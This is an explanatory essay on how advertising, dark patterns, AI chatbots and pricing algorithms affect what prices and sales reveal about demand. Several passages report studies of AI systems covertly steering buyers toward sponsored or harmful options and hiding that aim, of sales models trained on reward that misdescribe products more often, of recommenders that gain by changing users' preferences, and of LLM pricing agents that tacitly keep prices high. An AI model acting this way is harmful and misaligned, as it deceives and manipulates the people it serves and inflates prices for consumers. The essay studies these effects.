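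The economy has spent $60 on something worth $30 by the buyer's earlier tastes and $90 by their later ones. If we use the earlier tastes, the sale was a waste, but so would be a music course that taught someone to love opera. Using the later tastes lets the seller influence the standard by which we judge the sale.

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman argued that markets produce too much advertising, even judged by people's tastes after seeing the ads and with the seller's extra profit counted as a benefit. The main reason is that advertising can raise the price of units that people would have bought anyway. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at $10, and each costs $6 to make. A $200 campaign lets it sell 110 units at $12, so its profit rises from $400 to $460. If buyers now value the 10 added units at an average of $12.50, those units are worth $65 more than they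 cost to make, so the economy has spent $200 to gain $65. The firm still gains because its customers pay $2 more for each of the other 100 units.

Shapiro's *Advertising and Welfare* (1980) objected that this argument fails when there is more than one consumer, because advertising can also change who gets the goods. Suppose one of the original 100 buyers values a unit at $11 and drops out when the price reaches $12. Someone the campaign has persuaded to value it at $20 buys it instead. Judged by tastes after the campaign, that swap adds $9 of value, which Dixit and Norman's calculation leaves out.

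Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, avoided the choice between earlier and later tastes by assuming that tastes never change. On their account, people have preferences over combinations of goods and advertisements, and an advertisement makes the product more desirable, as butter does toast. The analyst then has to ask how the advertisement affects the person who sees it. It might make the watch more glamorous to own, or it might make people without the watch feel like failures. If feeling like a failure is as bad for the buyer as losing $50, they would still pay up to $90 for the watch, but owning it would leave them only $40 better off than if they had never seen the advertisement.

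| Standard | Benefit to the buyer | Cost of watch and advertising | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes before the advertisement | $30 | $60 | −$30 |
| Tastes after it | $90 | $60 | +$30 |
| Advertisement as part of the good, if it adds glamour | $90 | $60 | +$30 |
| Advertisement as part of the good, if it shames people without a watch | $40 | $60 | −$20 |

The buyer pays $80 in every row, so we can't tell from sales data which row is right. Of the three approaches, Becker and Murphy's addresses the best question, but it also needs the most evidence from outside the market. The same difficulty arose with the TikTok users who needed $55 to quit alone but would have paid to be rid of the app.

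### Hidden fees and hidden exits

Some selling techniques make it harder to choose well without changing buyers' tastes. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an experiment that the ticket marketplace StubHub ran in August 2015. The company had been showing prices with all fees included. For about ten days, it randomly assigned half of its several million American visitors to a version that showed the fees, about 15 percent of the ticket price, only at checkout.

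Visitors in the hidden-fee group spent about 21 percent more than those who saw the full price from the start. They were 14 percent more likely to buy anything, and those who bought spent about 5 percent more, partly by choosing seats closer to the stage. When the fee appeared at checkout, 19 percent of the visitors who had got that far went on to buy, compared with 33 percent in the other group. But so many more had reached checkout that total sales still rose. Blake and colleagues suggest that by then some buyers felt the ticket was already theirs, or didn't want to search again. Experience helped only a little, since the most frequent visitors still spent 15 percent more when the fees were hidden.

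StubHub then hid its fees across the whole site, and sellers began listing better seats. They responded to demand without needing to know its cause, as Hayek's tin users respond to scarcity, but part of this demand came from how the site displayed its fees.

Interface designers can also make it harder to refuse. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested this by offering people a data protection and identity theft plan. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* explains that participants believed their own money was at stake, though they were never charged. Strahilevitz (2022) reported that 11 percent accepted when the offer was neutral, 26 percent under a mildly manipulative design and 42 percent under an aggressive one. The last figure falls to 37 percent if we count people who quit partway through as refusing. Even then, the aggressive design accounts for about seven in ten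 of the acceptances.

Small obstacles seem to account for much of sellers' influence on what people choose. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie banners on the sites they visited. In preliminary results, hiding the other options behind one extra click raised consent the most, while purely visual changes had smaller effects. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner used no tricks, so a high rate of consent doesn't by itself show manipulation.

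### Chatbots that sell

A chatbot can adapt its pitch to each customer, which no web page layout can do. Companies have so far kept most advertising outside the chatbot's own words. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show ads below its answers to users on its Free and Go plans, Google may place ads within its AI search summaries in some markets, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. The paper found no publicly documented product that auctions space inside the answer. Researchers have been testing what would happen if chatbots promoted products in their answers.

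Werner, Soraperra and Calvano (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, gave people a hypothetical choice between two products and found that a chatbot could shift their choice without their noticing. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, used worse options, such as excessive or nonexistent products, and split 233 participants between financial and emotional scenarios. In the financial scenarios, people who talked to an assistant with a hidden agenda moved toward a harmful option about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent (in the paper's results) or 36 percent (in its abstract) for those who talked to a neutral one. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics made little difference, so the hidden goal was enough. Of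 the people misled in the financial scenarios, 79 to 87 percent still called the assistant helpful. Nobody was spending real money, though, and people may take less care with imaginary purchases.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to real shopping. In January and February 2026, the researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to one of five leading AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Participants then chose whether to keep their book or take $1 instead, and chose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

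| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22% | 3% | −1 point (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 27% | 4% | −3 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% | about −5 points |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% | −5 points |
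| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% | about −5 points |

If the third row were a sales record, the average sponsored book would look about six times as popular as the average unsponsored one, even though the sponsored books were chosen at random. Any reduction in the effect from the warning and labels was too small for the experiment to detect reliably. All five models were about equally persuasive.

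It is less clear that the chatbots made anyone worse off. In every version, between 30 and 39 percent of participants kept their book when offered the dollar, with no reliable difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbots genuinely convinced people. But about two-thirds took $1 instead of a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40, so most of them can't have wanted the book very much. People are easy to steer between things they hardly care about, and such steering does them little harm. After learning the truth, roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book they were persuaded to choose gave it up.

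Larger losses look possible. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle nudge from the company deploying them, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. It also found that asking the chatbot for a comparison table is a simple defense.

That defense works against the tactic that seems to have mattered most in the book experiment. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but people were most likely to choose one when the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. Hayek was confident that no producer can determine what people want, but he was relying on rivals to make their own case. When a single assistant describes every product, buyers hear a rival's case only in the assistant's words.

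### What a system gains by changing its customers

The researchers had to tell these chatbots to persuade, but a system can learn to persuade from its reward alone. If it is rewarded for the number of sales, it can increase its reward equally well by finding out what customers want or by changing what they want. Training will strengthen whichever raises sales, even if nobody at the company intended it.

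El and Zou (2025) observed a small version of this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models to write sales pitches that simulated customers would prefer. After training, these customers chose the pitches of one model, a version of Meta's Llama, over those of its untrained version about 56 percent of the time, and real people did so at the same rate. The share of its pitches that misdescribed the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, despite instructions to stay truthful. The other model also misdescribed products more often, though from a lower starting rate, and its sales hardly improved. These changes are small, but they came from a single round of training that rewarded dishonesty only if it helped sales.

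Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out the incentive in general. Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person's reward function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change in response to what the system does. In their main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then stops, he goes back to normal. He rates its actions differently in each state of mind:

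| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, as a recommender does when it learns from clicks. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, because he comes to want them after the first step, while leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. The system therefore scores highest over three or more steps by converting Bob, even though this was what he wanted least at the outset.

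Rewarding the system only for immediate results removes the incentive in Bob's case, but it encourages clickbait, which gets clicks and later loses the user's trust. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to avoid that problem.

The alternative is to decide which of Bob's wants should count, and each answer has a cost:

- **His later wants.** This makes things worse, because a single step is now enough. A converted Bob gives that step 100, while an unconverted Bob gives being left alone 10. Carroll and colleagues note that chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers face a similar incentive, which may help explain why they flatter.
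- **His earlier wants.** The system now leaves Bob alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his wants, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to change his mind. A person's earlier wants can also make them miserable. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he turns out to dislike.
- **Both.** The system may act only if neither version of Bob would rate the result below being left alone throughout. That protects him, because Bob as he is now rates any dose of conspiracy theories below being left alone. But when two versions of a person disagree this sharply, the rule can leave the system nothing to do, even where its influence would help.

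The third rule seems less reasonable when applied to Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. After she exercises, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the scores can do both. The rule would also have to depend on how the person's preferences change, for instance whether the system misled them.

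Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find an objection to each. They remain cautiously hopeful because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wants are changing. But friends, unlike sellers, don't usually make money from what the person buys.

### Signs of manipulated demand

An observer who can't see inside the seller's system has to look for evidence in how buyers behave. The most familiar signs are high rates of regret and returns. If two shops sell the same coat, and the one that shows a false countdown gets twice as many back, the countdown probably accounts for some of its sales. Comparing return rates across different goods is riskier, since people return a lot of clothing because it doesn't fit.

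A lack of regret is even weaker evidence. StubHub buyers who had faced hidden fees were about 3 percent less likely than other buyers to abandon the site over the following year, perhaps because they had found it reliable in other ways. Buyers also can't regret a trick they never noticed, and the readers in the book experiment showed no sign of regret until the researchers explained what had happened. Someone influenced as deeply as Bob may feel no regret even after an explanation, because he now judges the influence by the tastes it gave him.

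Demand that shrinks when buyers learn what the seller is doing comes closest to the definition of manipulated demand, but how much it shrinks can depend heavily on what the observer discloses. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The conversation moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no difference, since nearly everyone already knew. Also showing people the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, reduced the shift to 6.3 points. An observer who had tried only the label would have concluded that the chatbot's influence was harmless.

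The timing of price disclosure also affects demand. StubHub's customers all saw the full price before they paid, but they bought more when the company showed it later in the purchase than when it showed it at the start.

Honest persuasion can also fail this test. The policy chatbot was instructed to use facts and evidence, so some people who discounted its arguments after seeing those instructions may have discounted true ones. People dislike it when others set out to persuade them, and if someone cancels a good insurance policy when they learn that the agent earned a commission, that doesn't show they didn't need it.

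A third clue is that buyers will pay to be protected from a seller's influence. The phone users who valued a tool for limiting their own screen time at $4.20 gave this kind of evidence about their habits, and a shopper who pays for an assistant that takes no advertising may be giving it about sellers. Such payments are hard to fake, but they understate the problem when the people most affected don't know about it or can't afford the fee. Only 22 percent of the readers whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade noticed any bias, and the others would have had no reason to buy protection. This finding counts against the skeptics of regulation whom Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues describe in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, who expect motivated consumers to look after themselves.

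Such payments can also overstate the problem, because people pay to avoid advertising that merely bores them. A video service that doubled the length of its ad breaks would probably sell more ad-free subscriptions, and might profit as a result. The increase in subscriptions would reflect how tiresome the breaks had become, whether or not the ads changed what anyone bought.

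## Do prices set by algorithms still carry information?

Even when sellers don't change what buyers want, a firm without close rivals can make a plentiful good look scarce. Suppose the five buyers, who would pay up to $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, face a single firm that can make any number of units for $3 each. Competing firms would push the price down to about $3 and sell four units. The single firm's profit would be $4 at a price of $4, $9 at $6, $10 at $8 and $7 at $10, so it charges $8 and sells two units.

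Quantities helped to explain the price rise in the earlier example, but they don't help here, because a fire that destroyed all but two units could lead to the same price and quantity. The $8 price is still good evidence that the two people who bought each valued a unit at $8 or more. But it is no longer evidence of what another unit would cost to make, and the buyers who value a unit at $6 and $4 go without one even though it would cost only $3 to make. If the good were Hayek's tin, its users would be looking for substitutes even though the half-idle mine could produce more.

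How far a firm can raise its price depends on how easily its buyers leave. Let *c* be the cost of one more unit, and let *ε* be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price *p* rises by 1 percent. The most profitable price satisfies

(*p* − *c*) / *p* = 1 / *ε*.

If a unit costs $6 and *ε* is 3, the firm charges $9, and a third of that is markup. Raising the price by 1 percent, or 9 cents, would bring in about $9 more on every 100 units but lose three sales that each earned $3, so the firm has no reason to change it. Suppose the firm's rivals begin to match its price increases, so its buyers can't switch to a cheaper seller. If *ε* falls to 2 as a result, the most profitable price rises to $12, even though costs are the same and nobody wants the good more than before.

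### Programs that learn not to undercut

Firms that agree to match each other's prices form a cartel, which most countries forbid. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs could get the same result without an agreement. In its main simulation, two firms used these programs to price similar products that cost $1 each to make. Competing firms would have charged about $1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged about $1.92.

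The programs used a simple method called Q-learning. Each kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers might have charged in the last round and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells. A cell held the program's estimate, *Q*, of its profit now and later if it charged that price in that situation. After each round the program updated the cell it had just used:

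new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best *Q* in the new situation).

Here *α* sets how fast the program learns, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts (0.95 in the main tests). The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate.

The programs earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a single owner could have made. To see why neither undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its price, from $1.78 to about $1.54 in a typical case, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it. On this reading, the programs had learned by trial and error that undercutting starts a price war, which is also what holds a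 human cartel together.

Other tests fit that reading. When *δ* was only 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to later punishment, their share of the extra profit fell from about 85 to 16 percent. The share was 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) offers a different explanation, in which the programs never learn that undercutting would be profitable. Each program starts by trying prices at random while its rival does the same, so its early estimates reflect a rival that will soon behave differently. Because a program updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged, a price that looked poor early on may rarely be tried again. Both programs can then settle on high prices without any threat of retaliation.

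The two explanations lead to different predictions about programs that have no memory of the last round and so can't punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues found that such programs earned little extra profit beyond what the coarse list of 15 prices would produce anyway. Lambin repeated the exercise, found prices above the competitive level, and concluded that punishment doesn't cause them. That conclusion depends on how large the excess is. If it is small, punishment would still account for most of the remaining excess in programs with memory.

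Theory partly supports Lambin. Xu and Zhao (2024) proved that in a broad class of symmetric games, including price competition, the only outcomes that survive persistent small experiments are strict Nash equilibria of a single round, in which any seller that changed its price alone would earn less. High prices are then a sign that the sellers have learned too little. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that buy and sell stored electricity and also traced seemingly collusive behavior to poor exploration. They argued that a regulator could prevent it by intervening while the programs learn.

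This kind of collusion may also be hard to achieve in practice. At typical settings, Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years if they changed prices once an hour. *Artificial Collusion*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, adds that the rivals must all start the same program at the same moment with the same settings and keep using it, even though another pricing rule does better. It argues that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate this closely.

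### Language models as price setters

Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating with the competitor. One version of the instructions repeated that profit came first, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the second version charged $1.69 on average, well above the competitive price of $1.47. Agents with the first version usually charged even more, sometimes over $1.92. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents with either version agreed every time they were asked that undercutting sells more.

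The agents wrote plans for themselves between rounds. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in these plans mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and found that the agent then set substantially higher prices. When they repeated the main experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions, the average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72, still above the competitive level after two years of progress in AI models.

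But all of these agents faced near copies of themselves. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, made the sellers differ, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent, one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
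| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

An observer could therefore put more trust in prices where there are many sellers or where sellers use different kinds of software. A difference in model size did not make prices more trustworthy, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

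The information that a seller's agent receives may matter more than the model it runs on. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where the cheaper of two sellers takes every customer, which should push prices almost down to cost. Prices stayed high when agents saw the full record of their rival's prices and chose a new price every round, but fell nearly to cost when agents saw a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. In further tests that changed one feature at a time, in a market with differing products, hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the record made the most difference, though individual runs varied a lot. Most of the conventional learning programs in the study also ended up pricing near cost, so automated pricing doesn't always lead to high prices.

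Public prices let users of tin adjust to distant events, but they also let sellers watch one another, which complicates Hayek's argument. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, because the case treated shared information as a way to coordinate.

When the programs are buying, prices can instead understate an item's value. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid for an item that both valued equally, in auctions where the winner paid its own bid. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits each made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value. Since only one agent could win each auction, the winning bid must have averaged about 77 percent of that value.

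### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, because firms rarely disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the spread of pricing software among German petrol stations. They used sudden changes in each station's pricing to infer when it adopted the software. Stations that choose such software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the chains' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

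Adopting the software raised margins only at stations with a rival nearby. If it had just helped managers price better, stations without rivals should have gained too. Keppo and colleagues summarize the study as finding that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted. This pattern is hard to explain unless the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show whether the programs punished undercutting or failed to learn to undercut. The supplier's design may also have made stations' prices move together, since Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems.

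Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it has trouble with these programs, which can reach high prices without one. American officials have at least warned firms not to blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### When platforms and sellers exploit the same AI buyer

Sales can become poor evidence of what people want even if no price changes. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated six sellers, a platform that ranked their products, and an AI agent that chose for shoppers. The platform could rank by quality or by how much sellers paid for prominence, and could award badges or add decoy products. Sellers could pay for a better position and fill their descriptions with wording that AI agents favor. The platform and the sellers each used Q-learning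 to find what was profitable for them, without communicating.

Affonso measured the benefit to shoppers as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When the platform and the sellers both learned, this benefit was 37.1 percent lower than when the platform ranked products by quality and sellers described them honestly. It fell by 27 percent when only the platform learned, and rose by 9.6 percent when only the sellers learned, because the better sellers could afford to promote themselves more. Those two effects add up to a loss of 17.4 percent, less than half the loss when both learned. When the platform counted payments in its ranking, the worst product's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 percent. That product sold for 0.32 and was worth 0.20 in the model's units.

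The platform and sellers were simulated learners, but the AI buyer was a formula with fixed biases, which Affonso set to match published tests of real models. In this formula, first place adds 1.30 to a product's score, while the differences in quality and price together amount to about 0.15. The size of the harm therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the buyer gives far more weight to first place than to quality and price. When Affonso removed the biases, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together almost disappeared.

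Affonso also fixed every price at cost plus a set markup, so the simulation can't show whether prices would rise. It does show how an observer who watched only prices could miss that shoppers were receiving worse and worse products.

### A different price for every buyer

A seller that knows its customers well enough can charge each of them a different price. Suppose the single firm from the start of this section learns the most each of the five buyers would pay and charges just under that. It sells four units, at about $10, $8, $6 and $4, and earns nearly $16 instead of $10. Two buyers who had gone without now get a unit, so the waste disappears, but the buyers keep almost none of the benefit.

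The firm now knows more about willingness to pay than any public price could show, and everyone else knows less. An outsider who collected all four prices would find an average of $7, though the good costs $3 to make and the last buyer values it at $4. Hayek's engineer could act on a dial because it showed everyone the same reading, but each buyer here sees only their own quote. If it rises from $8 to $10, they can't tell whether the good has become scarcer or the firm has found out about their pay raise.

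An AI system with access to the firm's records could learn a good deal from them, though a buyer's willingness to pay a high price might still reflect wealth. The records would also become less reliable as shoppers learned that looking eager raises their next quote, because they would then have a reason to look indifferent.

Measuring how common personalized pricing is can be hard, because it takes many shoppers comparing prices for the same item. Fortune (2025) reported that the grocery delivery company Instacart would end a program under which some customers saw different prices for the same item, after a Consumer Reports experiment found nearly 75 percent of its grocery items at more than one price. This doesn't prove that the prices were personalized, because testing prices at random would produce the same pattern. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's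 second-hand marketplace, among firms that have adopted generative AI for pricing, but AI pricing doesn't have to be personalized either, since an AI system can set one fare for everyone who asks at the same moment.

Lawmakers have mostly started by requiring disclosure. European Union rules that took effect in 2022 required online sellers to tell consumers when an automated system had personalized a price, and New York State passed its own disclosure law in 2025. Buyers who see such a notice have reason not to infer much from the quoted price, but they still can't see what anyone else paid, so disclosure doesn't restore a common price.

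### Trading programs and asset prices

In financial markets, people who never trade also depend on prices for information. A company deciding whether to expand may look at its share price, which combines what many investors know. Suppose a share trades at $100 and two funds have each learned it is worth $110. If they compete, each hurries to buy before the other, which pushes the price close to $110. If both hold back, the price might reach only $104. The funds can then keep buying below $110, and everyone else has a worse estimate of the company's value.

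Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading programs can learn to hold back in this way. In their simulated market, programs with private information earned more than they would have under competition, without agreeing or communicating, and the market became less efficient. The programs reached this outcome in two ways, which resemble the two explanations of Calvano's results.

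The first is a form of punishment, and it appears when others do little random trading. The programs can see the price but not each other's orders. An unusually large price move suggests that a rival has traded too heavily, and the others respond by trading heavily themselves, which reduces everyone's profits. With more random trading, the programs can no longer tell from the price who traded heavily, and a bias in learning takes the place of punishment. As Hadfield and Koh explain it, bad luck can make aggressive trading look worse than it is. The programs then stop trying it, and all of them trade cautiously.

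These results come from simulations. Goldstein (2026) told a European Central Bank forum that limited data make it hard to study the question in real markets. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" and asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers themselves say nobody agreed to anything. A court would have to take that objection seriously, but it makes no difference to an investor who relies on a price of $104 for a share worth $110.

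## What do prices show when AI agents do the buying?

Programs already trade shares for investors, and AI agents could come to buy almost everything else for shoppers. An agent bids according to its estimate of what its user wants, which can be wrong. (AI systems that spend for their own ends are a separate problem.) Hadfield and Koh distinguish two harms from such mistakes. Users may get the wrong goods at given prices, just as if they had made the mistakes themselves. The mistakes may also move prices, so that prices no longer reflect how much people want one thing compared with another. Hadfield and Koh argue that prices will still reflect this if each buyer is too small to affect them much and the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero.

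### When mistakes cancel

Suppose agents bid for the five buyers with limits of $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. One agent mistakes its user's $6 limit for $4.50, and another mistakes its user's $4 limit for $5.50. The mistakes cancel, so the three units still sell for about $5 each. But the $4 buyer now gets a unit instead of the $6 buyer, so the total value falls from $24 to $22. The price is as good a guide as before, even though both users are worse off, because one pays about $5 for something worth $4 to them and the other misses out on a unit worth $6 to them.

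In a larger market, suppose each of *N* agents buys one unit fewer for every extra dollar on the price, and one unit more for every dollar by which it overestimates the good's worth to its user. If supply is fixed, the price is wrong by exactly the average of the agents' errors. Let *σ* be the typical size of one agent's error (its standard deviation), and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The sum of all the errors has variance *Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρσ*². The first term comes from the agents individually and the second from the pairs. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the error in the price:

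*σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*).

If *σ* is $10, the typical error in the price is:

| Number of agents | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.00 | $1.41 | $5.07 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.01 | $1.00 | $5.00 |

As the market grows, the price error shrinks toward zero if the agents' errors are independent, but only to *σ*√*ρ* if they are correlated, where *σ* is the standard deviation of each agent's error and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' errors. With a correlation of 0.25, 10,000 agents are about as informative as four independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect by comparing two agents, makes the price error in a market of 10,000 about ten times as large as it would be with independent errors.

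Adding more agents doesn't shrink errors in the same direction either. If agents overestimate the good's value by $3 on average, the price is $3 too high regardless of the number of agents. Sponsorship may cause such errors, as when most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

Prices can also be wrong even when the errors in agents' price limits average zero. Suppose 1,000 people each value a unit at exactly $5 and there are 300 units, so the price is $5. If half of their agents set the limit at $6 and half at $4, the errors average zero, but 500 agents compete for 300 units at up to $6. The price therefore rises to $6, which is more than a unit is worth to anyone. For the price to stay accurate, the errors in how much agents would buy at each price must average zero. In this example, 500 agents would buy at $5.50, when none should.

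### Why agents err together

Agents that run on the same model share that model's errors. Suppose half the variance in each agent's errors comes from its model and half from misunderstandings about its user. If two equally popular models serve the whole market and their errors are unrelated, the average correlation between two agents' errors is 0.25. With eight such models, it would be about 0.06, and the typical price error would fall from $5 to $2.50.

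Adding models helps much less if they all make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that the models learned from much of the same internet text, were pushed toward similar habits by training on human ratings, and have similar designs. If models' shopping errors had a correlation of 0.78, going from two models to eight would reduce the price error only from about $6.70 to $6.40.

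That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, they share an error that neither could have avoided. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how we expect independent models to behave, and on which models and questions we compare.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard, when both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

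Users who each pick the best agent can make the price less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. In the market with eight unrelated models, suppose a ninth appears with a typical error of $8 instead of $10, and everyone switches to it. Every user now has a better agent, but the correlation between agents' errors rises from about 0.06 to 0.5, so the typical price error rises from $2.50 to about $5.70.

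*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that the products recommended by ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews varied between systems and across repeated observations. This variation may annoy a shopper who wants one right answer, but it makes two users of the same assistant less likely to buy the same wrong product.

Agents can also copy one another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave agents the titles of 48 new songs. Each agent chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents judged alone, while others saw how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing the counts shifted the recommendations of all 13 models away from those they made independently. On average, the shift was about nine times as large as the shift in people's choices in an earlier experiment when the songs were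 in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first. With popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents were a better predictor of a song's later success than its appeal to agents who judged alone.

The human participants had listened to music and downloaded it, so this comparison is loose. Models with higher scores on general ability also herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure in the version that put popular songs first. But shops have popularity counts too. If a few early purchases make a kettle a "best seller", later agents may buy it for that reason, and the sales record will contain thousands of purchases that all depend on the first few.

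### What agents bought in a mock shop

In 2025, researchers built a mock online shop called ACES to test what influences which products AI agents buy. An agent sees a page of eight products and buys one. The researchers shuffled the products between trials and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure the effect of each.

Different models chose different products. One model chose a particular watch in 45 percent of purchases, while another chose it in only about 25 percent. If shoppers switched from one model to the other, the watch's sales would change a great deal even though the shoppers' preferences stayed the same.

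The researchers also worked out how much more a seller could charge, without losing sales, after a change to its listing:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the second row to the first | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gets the shop's "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Number of reviews doubles | +19% | +37% | +17% |
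| Gets a "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

A higher rating is at least some evidence that a lamp is good, unlike a place in the top row. Affonso's simulation of collusion between a platform and its sellers relied on biases like these. Affonso cites ACES as finding that agents chose from the top half of the page 77 percent of the time. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Affonso also cites Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where agents tended to take the first offer they received, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as better quality.

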